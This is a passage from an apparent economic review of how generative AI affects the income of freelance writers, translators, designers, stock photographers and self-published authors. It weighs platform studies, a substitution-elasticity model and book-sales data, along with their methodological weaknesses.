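Hui and colleagues' estimate for earnings is less certain. It shrinks from 5.2% to 3.5% without their adjustments for each freelancer's past jobs, income and ratings, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

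### Image work

The evidence that image generators took work from freelance designers is weaker. Hui and colleagues found that designers, image editors and artists lost about as much as writers after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. But another early analysis of Upwork, by Liu and colleagues, found no effect on image work, according to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers. Liu and colleagues thought the tools of the time were still too narrow.

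The 17% fall in image postings that Demirci and colleagues report depends on how they averaged the data. Two of their three alternative methods give a fall of 10–12%. They also calculated the fall within each country and weighted every country equally, so a country with five postings a week counts as much as the United States.

Their summary of each job type's share of all postings shows a different result for image work. Graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% of postings before the image generators to 30.2% afterwards, an increase of about 10%. The comparison jobs rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, or 11%, so image work kept pace with them almost exactly across the whole platform. The same check on writing gives a fall of 28%, close to the published 30%. The image result therefore mostly depends on the averaging, unlike the writing result.

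These estimates also stop in 2023, and image generators have improved greatly since. Siddiq and Zhang's data run to 2026 but can't show the effect of newer image generators. They measured exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' narrowest score, which covers only text software, so photography scores almost zero. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which compares Upwork postings in the first halves of 2025 and 2026, reports that demand for AI-related work is moving towards creative production. Some illustrators and video editors may therefore be getting new orders because they use AI, but postings don't show whether the people who win this work are the ones who lost earlier work.

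### Translators

Translators have competed with free software for much longer than writers or illustrators have. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, who found that Google's machine translation had already reduced translators' employment by about 5% on average. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their analysis for this reason.

A study that begins in 2021 therefore measures only what ChatGPT added to an older decline. Similarly, the baseline without generative AI in CISAC's forecast should include translators' losses to Google Translate, which would still exist in that scenario. Comparing translators' income in 2028 with their income in 2010 would attribute too much of the loss to generative AI.

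Teutloff and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of the recent loss. Postings for translation between Western European languages fell by 23% relative to the comparison group, while postings for less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well at the time, fell less. A general slump in demand for translation would probably have affected all languages similarly, so this pattern is some of the best evidence that AI caused the fall. It also suggests that translators of other languages were protected only while the models translated those languages poorly.

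In Siddiq and Zhang's data, translation is the most exposed kind of work on Upwork, but they did not estimate translators' loss separately. They fitted a straight line through all kinds of work, from photography (0.02 on the exposure scale) through accounting (0.20) to legal translation (0.80), and the 7% loss is the line's value at the top end. Translators could have lost more or less than that.

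These results can be compared with PMP Strategy's forecast, based on expert opinion, that translators and adapters in film and television would lose 56% of their income by 2028. Income depends on both the number of jobs and the fee for each. If subtitlers' orders fell by 23%, fees on the remaining work would have to fall by about 43% to produce a 56% loss (0.77 × 0.57 ≈ 0.44). If orders halved, a 12% cut in fees would be enough.

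A large fee cut is possible because many clients no longer order a translation from scratch. They run the text through software and pay someone to correct the result, which is known as post-editing. Rajpal (2026) notes in *From Producing to Validating* that clients pay less for post-editing than for translation, although finding errors in fluent text can take more care than translating it. The platform evidence supports PMP Strategy's view that translators are among the creative workers most at risk, and it makes a loss of well over 20% plausible, but it doesn't confirm a loss of 56%. Translating contracts and product pages for online clients is also a different business from subtitling a television series.

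Cheaper translation has also created some new activity. Hui and colleagues mention research that found machine translation increased small businesses' exports on eBay. Most of these sellers would probably never have hired a translator for their listings, so translators lost little from this use, but the gains went to the sellers.

### What could be wrong with the estimates

Companies that had hired freelancers online during the pandemic may have cut back later for reasons unrelated to AI. In Demirci and colleagues' data, postings fell even for the comparison jobs, by about a fifth for data entry and about 7% for audio and video in the average country. A comparison group removes the effect of a slump that affects all jobs equally. But if the slump reduced marketing departments' spending on blog posts more than other companies' spending on data entry, the estimates overstate AI's effect.

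Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each type of work, and found that postings fell more for the types searched for most. This fits an AI effect better than a marketing slump, though writing ranked first for both searches and the fall in postings. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* reports that, over two years, content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall, but that comparison can't separate AI from a marketing slump either.

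Demirci and colleagues' comparison jobs include data entry, much of which AI can do, so those jobs probably lost some work to it too. The work that Siddiq and Zhang treat as unexposed includes audio and music production, which now competes with services such as Suno. AI's effect on these comparison groups narrows the gap that the studies measure, so both underestimate the loss.

The 24% estimate of what writers and translators lost could instead be too high, because a company that saves money on text may spend it on web design. If AI caused part of the 17% growth in Teutloff and colleagues' unaffected groups, the true figure is closer to 11%. Graphic design is the most likely source of such growth, but Teutloff and colleagues got almost the same result when they excluded it.

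Hui and colleagues collected freelancers' profiles in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang did so in March 2026, so both studies miss freelancers who had already closed their accounts. If the people who lost the most were the most likely to leave, both studies underestimate the loss.

Clients who leave the platform bias the results the other way, toward overstating losses. A publisher that likes a particular editor may stop posting jobs and hire that editor directly, which removes a posting without reducing the editor's income. Postings are also an imperfect measure of paid work, since only about a quarter of those in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a hire. If casual clients who rarely hired anyone were the first to try ChatGPT instead, postings would fall by more than freelancers' income.

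The three older studies follow freelancers for five to ten months after ChatGPT's release, when most clients had barely tried it and its writing was much worse than today's. Some clients may have switched out of curiosity and later returned to human writers, which would make the early estimates too high. Siddiq and Zhang estimate a loss of 7.0% over their whole study period and 9.6% in its last year, which suggests that this was uncommon. The early studies are therefore more likely to understate the present loss for text work than to exaggerate it.

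### Whether skill and reputation protect

Experience has offered little protection on freelance platforms, whereas in the payroll data young workers in exposed occupations lost the most. Hui and colleagues found that earnings fell by roughly 14% for writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge and by about 5% for other writers. Some of this difference arises because a busy freelancer has more jobs to lose than someone who rarely finds work, but there is no sign that good ratings protected anyone. Hui and colleagues suggest that established freelancers may have suffered because they charged more and didn't lower their prices much when a cheap alternative appeared.

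Teutloff and colleagues found that postings for substitutable work fell by similar amounts for beginners and experienced freelancers. In complementary work, such as web development, postings for beginners fell by about 15% relative to the comparison group, while demand for experienced freelancers hardly changed. A company whose own junior staff can now do more with a chatbot may have less reason to hire a beginner from outside.

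For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang tested how well a freelancer's description, education, work history, ratings and price predicted the number of contracts. After ChatGPT's release, in the most exposed kinds of work, price became a stronger predictor and the others became weaker. Freelancers with strong profiles still attracted more work than those with weak ones, but their advantage shrank by about 6% compared with unexposed work, and by 10% in the last year. In that year, demand also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones.

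Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to make everyone's work similar, so they see less reason to pay for a better freelancer. Their analysis uses profiles and prices as they appeared in March 2026, which is a weakness because a translator who had cut their hourly rate by then is counted as cheap in 2021 too.

### What happens to prices

Interviews show how prices can fall even for freelancers who use AI. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelancers, and 13 did both. Most of those 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners or freelancers who didn't update their skills.

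One interviewee said local designers had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025, people were charging one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design templates and AI. A marketing freelancer said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients could bargain this way without actually using AI.

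Hasan calls this an adoption bind. Each freelancer gains by working faster, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, prices adjust to the shorter working time. The subtitlers' example in the previous section works the same way, with competition halving the price once AI had halved the hours. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The interviews therefore show how the bind could work but not how common it is.

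Rajpal's interviews with freelancers, which are still unpublished, suggest that cheap correction of machine drafts has also spread beyond translation.

The platform data don't show a clear fall in prices. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, clients' advertised budgets for substitutable jobs fell by about 12% relative to the comparison group, but the drop could be due to chance. Demirci and colleagues found that budgets for writing and coding jobs rose by almost 6% among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release.

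Average budgets can rise while every price falls, however, because clients use AI for the cheapest jobs first. Suppose a client advertises three writing jobs a month for $20, $30 and $100, an average of $50. The client then uses ChatGPT for the $20 job and cuts the other two budgets by 10%, to $27 and $90. The average budget rises to $58.50, but freelancers earn $117 a month instead of $150, or 22% less. To detect the 10% price cut, researchers would have to track the price of the same kind of job over time.

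Competition for the remaining jobs has increased. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, the number of applicants per posting for work that generative AI can substitute for rose by about 22% relative to the comparison group. This happened because the number of postings fell while the number of applicants barely changed.

### From a platform to a profession

Platform freelancers aren't typical of their professions, so a 24% fall on a freelance platform doesn't mean that writers and translators as a whole lost 24% of their income. The freelancers in Hui and colleagues' data earned an average of $181 a month on Upwork, so a 5% fall costs them about $9 a month on average. Only 16% lived in the United States, and many probably had another job or were studying. Hui and colleagues say that applying their results to the whole labour market is beyond the scope of their study.

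The kind of work differs too. Teutloff and colleagues found a clear fall only in jobs that clients expected to last up to three weeks, which make up about half of the substitutable postings. A publisher's contract with a novelist or literary translator usually runs for many months, and the publisher often chooses them for their style.

The effect on a profession's total income depends on how much of it comes from platforms and on what happens to the rest. Suppose translators in a country earn a tenth of their income from platforms, and that part falls by 23%. If their other income is unaffected, they lose 2.3% of the total. If their income from agencies and regular clients falls by half as much, or 11.5%, they lose almost 13%. Platform studies don't measure the other nine-tenths, so they can't distinguish between these outcomes.

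Some of the lost work may also have moved from freelancers to salaried staff. When a company's own copywriter uses a chatbot to write blog posts that a freelancer used to write, the freelancer loses income but the copywriter keeps a salary. Payroll data would show no change and platform data would show a loss, and both would be accurate. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report falls of 20–50% in demand for writing and translation on platforms, but effects below 1% in Denmark's employment records.

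One explanation for that gap is that AI is affecting platforms first. Clients there buy single tasks, which current software can already do, and salaried jobs could follow once AI can handle whole bundles of tasks. Another explanation is that platforms attract the work that is easiest to replace, in which case the losses will stay concentrated there. The Danish data end in 2024, so they can't show which is right.

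Platform totals can also hide losses. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported Upwork's finding that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while increasing demand for AI-related jobs. Upwork earns fees from both kinds of job and benefits from an encouraging story, but Teutloff and colleagues' data show the same shift. A platform can therefore keep its revenue while its writers and translators lose income, because few of them can switch to work such as building chatbots.

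Hasan, whose study had 30 participants, 25 of them students, argues that beginners need basic tasks to learn enough for harder ones. If fewer people can start with a low-priced logo or a product description, the effect on designers' and writers' incomes won't appear in any of these studies for years. Average income may even rise, because the people who never got started won't be counted.

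## Stock images and how easily buyers switch to AI pictures

Most people who need a picture, such as a journalist writing about petrol prices or a dentist designing a leaflet, don't hire anyone to make one. They search a website with hundreds of millions of photographs and illustrations and pay for a licence to use one. This trade in stock images was worth about $6.4bn in 2022, according to *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025). It offers better evidence on pictures than the freelance platforms do, because one large marketplace allowed AI images in some of its searches but not in others.

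### How stock photographers earn money

Photographers and illustrators, whom agencies call contributors, upload pictures with keywords so that customers can find them. Customers usually pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. On the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, contributors receive 33% of the price of each image a customer licenses. If a $30 plan covers ten images, that is about $1 a month for each image in use. Nearly all pictures cost the same, so a contributor can't respond to AI by charging less. Unlike an AI track in a royalty pool, an AI picture reduces a photographer's income only if the customer would otherwise have licensed a photograph.

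Getty Images banned AI-generated uploads in September 2022. Shutterstock also refused them from contributors but began selling pictures from its own generator. Adobe Stock announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images that contributors labelled. A ban protects photographers only partly, because customers can go to another agency or generate the picture themselves.

### One marketplace before and after AI images

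Goldberg and Lam don't name the marketplace they study. It announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images, and the policy took full effect about six months later. Contributors had to label AI images or risk losing their accounts. Because of copyright concerns, the marketplace did not allow AI in pictures showing real brands.

That exception let Goldberg and Lam use branded searches as the unaffected group in a difference-in-differences analysis. They collected 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors under 1,841 narrow search terms, of which 395 were brands such as Starbucks and Tesla and the rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball". Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) gives revised estimates from a newer version of the study.

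| Monthly effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All images uploaded | +119% | +136% |
| Human-made images uploaded | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists uploading human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| All images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Human-made images sold | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 column converts the logarithms in the paper's tables into percentages. The paper's introduction reads two of them directly as percentages, giving 78% more images and 39% more sales, and Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, repeats those lower figures.)

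Both versions estimate that sales of human-made images fell by around 30%. The 2025 version also found that a new human-made image became 5.6 percentage points less likely to sell at all. Before AI arrived, about 24% of new images in ordinary searches sold, so a photographer who had needed 42 uploads to sell ten pictures would then need about 54.

Sales of human-made images fell by about 38% under search terms with many images, compared with 23% under terms with fewer. Pictures of people need a signed release from the person shown, which is awkward when a generated face resembles somebody. Contributors cut back less on human-made images in searches for people (17%, against 23% in other searches), but sales of those images fell just as much.

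The remaining human sales also went to fewer contributors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, rose by about 540 points among human-made images from an average of 1,400, roughly as if seven equal sellers had become five. Some photographers therefore lost far more than 30%, and some probably lost nothing.

Goldberg and Lam's finding on variety changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their study. To measure variety, they used software to turn each picture into a list of about 1,000 numbers describing its content, then compared the lists. In 2025 they concluded that AI images added variety, by 28–35% according to the introduction but only about 6% in the main table. In the 2026 version, they report that AI images cluster in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value to buyers, while human contributors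 move into niches.

### How far to trust the 30%

Branded searches are an imperfect comparison group. About 82% of new images in branded searches sold, compared with 24% in ordinary searches, because news and business editors need pictures of specific things. The two groups had moved together before December 2022, which supports the comparison. But if photographers switched to brand pictures because of AI, they would have raised the numbers in the comparison group and made the estimated fall in human-made uploads too large.

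The number of artists who left is less certain than the number of sales lost. A photographer who switches entirely to AI drops out of the count of artists making human-made images but may still earn money on the site. Contributors can also stop uploading for reasons other than lost sales. After the free photo site Unsplash released 25,000 pictures for training commercial AI in 2020, contributors whose work was included uploaded fewer new pictures, according to *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*.

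Sales also fell by about 11% in the first six months after the announcement, when few AI images were on sale. Goldberg and Lam think that contributors left early and customers followed because there was less to choose from. Customers trying out Midjourney would have produced the same dip, since a tennis ball is easier to generate than a real Starbucks shop. Goldberg and Lam set aside buyers who make their own pictures, arguing that customers come to the marketplace for reliable sourcing and clear copyright. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies and so an interested party, reports in *The Silent Collapse* (2025) that 39% of marketers use AI to create images for social media, and stock sites have no record of the licences those marketers no longer buy.

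Market expansion is the weakest of the main findings. For every 100 human-made images customers would have licensed without AI, the 2026 estimates imply that they now license 182 images, of which 72 are human-made and 110 use AI. Each AI sale therefore displaces about 0.25 human sales (28/110), compared with 0.4 under the 2025 estimates.

The study doesn't know when each image sold, however, only whether it has ever sold. Its main estimates assume that images sell in their first month. When Goldberg and Lam instead spread the sales over several months, as they had observed in a smaller sample, the growth in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the loss of human sales barely changed. The displacement rate then comes out at about 0.7. (All three rates are rough, because the study averages over search terms of very different sizes.)

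Counting each image once also hides any change in how often best-sellers are licensed. A photograph licensed 500 times and one licensed once both count as sold, although the first earned 500 times as much. And some of the extra AI images may have gone to subscribers using up an allowance they had already paid for, who would then have taken more pictures without spending more.

### Why AI pictures sell on one site and not on another

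AI output has sold poorly in the market for 3D models, which is close to that for stock images. CGTrader offers more than two million 3D models, which architects and game designers build into their work. One in six uploads there is AI-generated, but AI models made up only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). They therefore earned about 40% as much per sale as human-made ones. One likely reason for the weak sales is that a 3D model has to work inside other software, whereas a blog picture only has to look right.

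Illustrators on Pixiv, the Japanese drawing site, reacted much as stock photographers did. Kim and colleagues found that the illustrators most exposed to AI avoided the tags that AI images used most and drew characters from a wider range of series. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that orders and revenue rose on a different art platform after generative AI arrived, mostly through personal rather than commercial orders.

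Buyers' taste for human work might slow the switch to AI. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with real money in a series of experiments with 1,025 Americans. Participants designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and an AI also designed games alone. Other participants stated what they would pay to play each game for a minute instead of a basic version. In the first experiment, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by professionals, such as graphic designers and game developers, also did worse than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no measurable difference.

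The professionals had expected their own games to fetch 17 cents more than the AI's. People in a trade may underestimate how much buyers will like the alternative, which matters for forecasts that rely on the judgement of creators or industry experts. But a one-minute game is very different from a wedding photograph, and the results for music point the other way, with ProMarket (2026) reporting that people are less willing to pay for music they know is AI-generated.

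A preference for human work also helps human artists only if buyers can recognise human work. Game buyers who weren't told whether the designer was a human or an AI guessed no better than chance. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who love a picture are more likely to believe that a human made it. In one case, 80% of those who loved a picture thought so, against 45% of everyone else. Such people may honestly say in a survey that they prefer human art and then choose an AI picture.

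*The economics of copyright and AI* (European Parliament, 2025) reports that in one set of real advertising campaigns, about half of the AI-generated stock photos drew more clicks than human-made ones, by up to 50%, and the other half drew fewer, by up to 25%. An advertiser can generate ten versions, run them for a day and keep the best, so photographers face more competition than the average quality of AI pictures suggests.

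### Agency accounts and payments for AI training

Getty Images, which also owns the cheaper site iStock, had revenue of $229.1m in the second quarter of 2026, 2.5% less than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026). Getty's chief executive said that iStock's online sales and the agency business were under pressure, while sales to large companies grew. The marketplace study would lead us to expect this, because a small business buying one generic picture can switch to AI more easily than a newspaper that needs a photo of last night's football match.

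Part of the loss may have come from fewer customers reaching stock sites. CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026) reports that Getty's managers said generative AI had sharply reduced search traffic to iStock. Photographers can lose sales this way even if customers like human-made pictures as much as ever.

Getty's wider troubles are much weaker evidence about photographers' income. *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (Ray, 2026) reports that Getty abandoned the merger in mid-2026 after a regulatory obstacle in Britain. CFi.CN puts the cost of ending the deal at over $100m. In October, Getty announced a restructuring with up to $533m of new money from the Getty family and an investment firm (Getty Images, *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment*, 2026).

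Other agencies' accounts are harder to use. Shutterstock (2026) describes itself in its third-quarter results as a provider of "creative and GenAI solutions" and has also licensed its library to AI developers, so its total revenue could rise while contributors' licence income fell. Most of Adobe's revenue comes from software such as Photoshop, so its totals are even less informative about Adobe Stock's contributors.

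Payments for AI training can offset some of the income contributors lose from licences, but they are probably small for most people. The European Parliament study counts deals worth at least $300m by September 2025, mainly with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors. If an AI company paid $100m for a library of 500 million images and the agency passed on a third, contributors would receive less than 7 cents per image. A photographer with 2,000 pictures would get a single payment of about $130, while one picture in use under the $30 plan earns about $12 a year.

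### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly buyers switch between human and AI work when the relative price changes. If σ is 3 and AI pictures become 1% cheaper compared with human ones, buyers use about 3% more AI pictures for each human picture. Each AI picture costs 1% less, so spending on AI rises by about 2% relative to spending on human work. If σ is 1, the two changes cancel out and the split of spending stays the same. If σ is below 1, cheaper AI would increase the human share of spending.

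If total spending is fixed, the human share of it is

*human share = 1 / (1 + k × (pA/pH)^(1−σ))*

where pA is the price of AI work, pH is the price of human work and k sets the starting share.

Suppose businesses in a city spend €1 million a year on pictures, €900,000 of it on human work, and the starting price ratio is 1. Then k is 1/9, because 1/(1 + 1/9) is 90%. If the price of AI pictures halves and σ = 3, the price term becomes (1/2)^(−2) = 4, so spending on AI rises from one-ninth to four-ninths of spending on human work. The human share falls to 1/(1 + 4/9), or 69%, and the income of the city's photographers and illustrators falls 23% to €692,000.

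| σ | Human share starts at 99% | Starts at 90% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.4% | −4% | −17% |
| 2 | −1% | −9% | −33% |
| 3 | −3% | −23% | −60% |
| 5 | −13% | −60% | −88% |

(The table gives the change in human revenue when the price of AI work halves and total spending stays the same.)

The starting share matters as much as σ. AI accounts for about 1% of CGTrader's revenue, so the site's sellers are close to the first column and would lose little at first, even if buyers switch easily. But each further halving of the AI price starts from a lower human share and so does more damage. Two halvings at σ = 3 leave human work with 36% of spending, the same share as one halving at σ = 5.

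Better quality at the same price works like a price cut. If a generated picture becomes twice as useful to a customer, its effective price halves. If AI pictures went from being worth the same as human ones to being worth more by the ratio of 47 to 37 cents in the games experiment, their effective price would fall by about 21%. If human pictures started with a 90% share, their revenue would then fall by about 6% at σ = 3.

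Fixed spending is a strong assumption, and it didn't hold in the stock marketplace. According to the 2026 estimates, human-made images fell to about 40% of images sold, but the number sold fell by only 28% because the total number of images sold grew. In the city example, total spending on pictures would have to grow by 30% to make up for the 23% loss.

### Looking for a value of σ

Goldberg and Lam's data can't show how buyers respond to a change in relative price, because AI and human images cost the same throughout on the marketplace they studied. The data do show roughly how buyers divide their choices when prices are equal, which is k in the formula (about 1.5, from 110 AI images for every 72 human ones). A forecaster would still have to guess how those choices change when AI images get cheaper.

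Published values of σ from other fields don't help much. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates of 0.5–0.7 for how American firms substitute between equipment and workers, but notes that these don't concern AI. Applied to pictures, they would mean that cheaper AI raises the human share, which doesn't fit a fall of around 30% in human sales. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) assumes, for illustration, a σ of 1 for newsletters that a person must check and edit, and 5 for work in which the human part matters little. All these values describe how machines and people combine to produce something, but a customer choosing a picture usually takes one or the other, so σ is probably higher for pictures.

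At the extreme, σ is infinite. In the model from *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, if the AI has learned from at most one creator, all buyers rank that creator's work and the AI's in the same order. The creator and the AI then can't both make sales, and a tiny price change can move the whole market from one to the other.

Researchers can estimate substitution better when they know what the products look like. A single substitution parameter, σ, implies that all pictures are equally close substitutes, but an AI picture of a tennis ball takes sales from photographs of tennis balls, not from portraits of a particular mayor. Han and Lee (2025), in *Copyright and Competition*, estimated substitution between fonts using images of the letters. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) recommends the same approach for books, art and films, and checks its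 estimates against people's second choices.

Even a good estimate for stock images might not apply to other work. A café owner choosing background music, a publisher choosing a cover and a newspaper choosing a war photograph face different risks if the AI version is slightly wrong. Laws and platform rules also change σ. For example, the marketplace's ban on AI in brand pictures kept σ at zero for those pictures, at least within the site.

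An estimate of σ can also go out of date. When AI pictures showed hands with six fingers, few buyers would accept them at any price, so σ was low. As AI pictures become harder to tell from human work, their effective price falls and σ rises. The formula holds σ constant, so it understates the loss. Buyers may also ignore small improvements and switch all at once when the software is good enough for their purpose. Someone looking only at data from the months before the switch would see little threat to human artists.

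For the city's picture-makers, a loss of 23–28%, as forecast for music, corresponds to a σ between about 3.0 and 3.3. PMP Strategy's forecast of a 56% loss for translators and adapters corresponds to 4.8, and its 12% for film and television royalties to 2.2. A σ of 2 would give a 9% loss, and a σ of 4 would give 41%. The marketplace studies don't rule out either value.

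## Books: AI-written titles and the income of other authors

Self-published authors set their own prices, and Amazon pays them 35% or 70% of the list price for each copy sold. At 70%, a $4.99 novel brings its author about $3.49, less a delivery charge. An AI-written novel on Amazon reduces that author's royalties only if a reader buys it instead. Authors who enrol in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, also earn a share of a common fund according to pages read, so AI books can reduce their income even if these authors lose no readers.

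### Market share in 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues drew a random sample of self-published fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles that had hardly sold. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales and prices from a private database that covers about 95% of e-book copies sold on Amazon. They multiplied copies sold by price to calculate what readers spent, which includes Amazon's cut.

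Chakrabarty and colleagues then ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a program that labels passages as human-written or not. None of the books came with a statement about whether it contained AI text.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold at launch | Share of revenue at launch | Share of copies sold, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | about 60% |
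| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 19% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | about 20% |

("At launch" means pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale. The last column covers all the sampled books on sale that quarter.)

A book in the bottom row earned about half as much as one in the top row. A few did very well, and the best-selling AI-heavy book took in $643,000 in its first year.

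The publisher that supplied the data has an interest in showing that AI harms authors, and its agreement with the researchers forbids releasing the sales records, so outsiders can't check them.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Books with no detected AI text had nearly all the sales in the sample in early 2023. Their share has since fallen to about 60%, but their revenue has risen because readers' quarterly spending on the sampled books grew 8.9-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. If books without AI text received about 60% of that spending in early 2026, their revenue grew more than fivefold (8.9 × 0.6 ≈ 5.3) rather than falling by 40%.

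Neither figure measures authors' incomes, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter covers books that had just come out, and later quarters include three years of releases. Every quarter excludes older books, which AI didn't write, so AI's share of all e-book sales must be smaller than its share of the sample.

The same problem affects the study's best-known result. The number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, and revenue per selling book fell by 54%. Much of that fall could occur without AI. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $300 in every later one. In the 13th quarter, 13 times as many books are on sale as in the first, but revenue is only 4.6 times as high. Revenue per book has fallen by 65%, although no author is worse off.

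Retellings of the figures introduced further errors. Holloway, in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, reported the 19-fold and 9-fold increases as rises of almost 20% and under 10%. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, compared 38-fold growth in the running total of books released with 7-fold growth in sales, which were counted for a single quarter.

The comparison of launch periods is much sounder because it counts 90 days of revenue for every book. In that comparison, revenue per book without AI text fell in seven of eight genres from 2023 to 2025. But revenue per book rose in all three groups in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, so AI can't be the only influence on these earnings.

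An author's income can rise even if revenue per book does fall. A novelist who earned $2,000 from each of three books a year and now earns $1,600 from each of four makes $6,400 instead of $6,000, for a third more work. Authors who use AI also complicate the count, because a romance writer's earnings from books drafted with a chatbot are recorded in the table as a loss of share for books without AI text.

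### Whether readers gained and authors lost

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search page to count new English-language e-books of all kinds, not only fiction. They found that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon said its own figures showed less growth but wouldn't share them, according to FlowingData (2026).

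To see how much readers used the new books, Reimers and Waldfogel sampled 331,360 of the ten million e-books released between 2020 and 2025. They counted customer ratings because Amazon doesn't publish sales. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

Their yearly totals make it possible to separate human-written releases from the rest:

| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI text | Books without it |
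|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29m | about 0 | 1.29m |
| 2023 | 1.76m | 23% | 1.35m |
| 2024 | 1.84m | 34% | 1.22m |
| 2025 | 3.08m | 53% | 1.45m |

The number of books without AI text therefore rose by about 13% over three years. If the same was true of fiction, the average revenue of these books could fall by up to 11% before their combined revenue fell.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before ChatGPT, because those authors have released more books since 2023. But the number of books released does not measure income, and an author might publish more because each book earns less.

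Their other evidence is more reassuring for authors. The number of ratings per human-written book stayed roughly constant, which is hard to reconcile with falling revenue in seven of eight fiction genres. Prices may have fallen while readership held up, or fiction may have done worse than other books. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of sales, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after release.

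Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. They didn't calculate the effect on other authors, but their published results allow a rough estimate. Consumer surplus in their model is nearly proportional to total reading of that year's releases, and the results imply that AI books made up about 12% of this reading in 2025. Of every 100 new releases read, about 88 were therefore human-written. Without AI books, total reading would have been about 7% lower, or about 93 books, all human-written. AI books therefore reduced reading of human-written books by about 5%.

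This loss depends on a setting for how readily readers swap one new book for another, which is close to the displacement rate. Reimers and Waldfogel took their main value from their own earlier work on books and also tried two others:

| Approximate displacement rate | Readers' gain in 2025 | Implied loss for human-written releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.44 | 7.2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

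The model counts reading taken from books released in earlier years as new reading, so authors with many older titles could lose more than it estimates. Its estimate is also for the average book, which hides large differences between books in this market.

### Which authors face the most competition

The number of new titles has grown more in non-fiction than in fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel titles as the busiest month of 2022, 6.9 times as many on sports and outdoors, and 5.3 times as many on self-help. Romance releases roughly tripled. Readers often choose travel guides by subject rather than author, so a new guidebook writer probably has less protection than a novelist with a following. But Chakrabarty and colleagues' revenue data cover only fiction, so they don't measure what guidebook writers have lost.

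Within fiction, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text held about 22 of the top 25 places (88%) in genres and months with the fewest AI releases, and about 16 (63%) in those with the most. Part of this gap arises because a group that publishes more books will usually win more places. Readers and Amazon's recommendations also favour high-ranking books, so losing a place can reduce sales further.

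Established authors may have some protection. Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in over 40% of recent books by authors who first published after 2022, and in about 10% of those by authors who had published before then. New human authors, who have no following yet, probably compete with AI books most directly.

### Detector error

Every result about "human" books depends on Pangram, and its mistakes affect the groups differently. According to its documentation, Pangram wrongly flags 0.04% of human-written texts. But a book counts as having no AI text only if Pangram flags none of its passages. If a novel contains 300 passages and the 0.04% applies to each one separately, about 11% of fully human novels would have at least one flagged passage (1 − 0.9996³⁰⁰). These novels would be wrongly counted in the middle group in the first table, and the true share of human books would be about 71%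 instead of 63%.

Such mistakes could hardly push a human novel above 25%. The bottom group is therefore more reliable, although its share of launch revenue falls from 15.2% with a cutoff of 10% flagged text to 7.1% with a cutoff of 50%.

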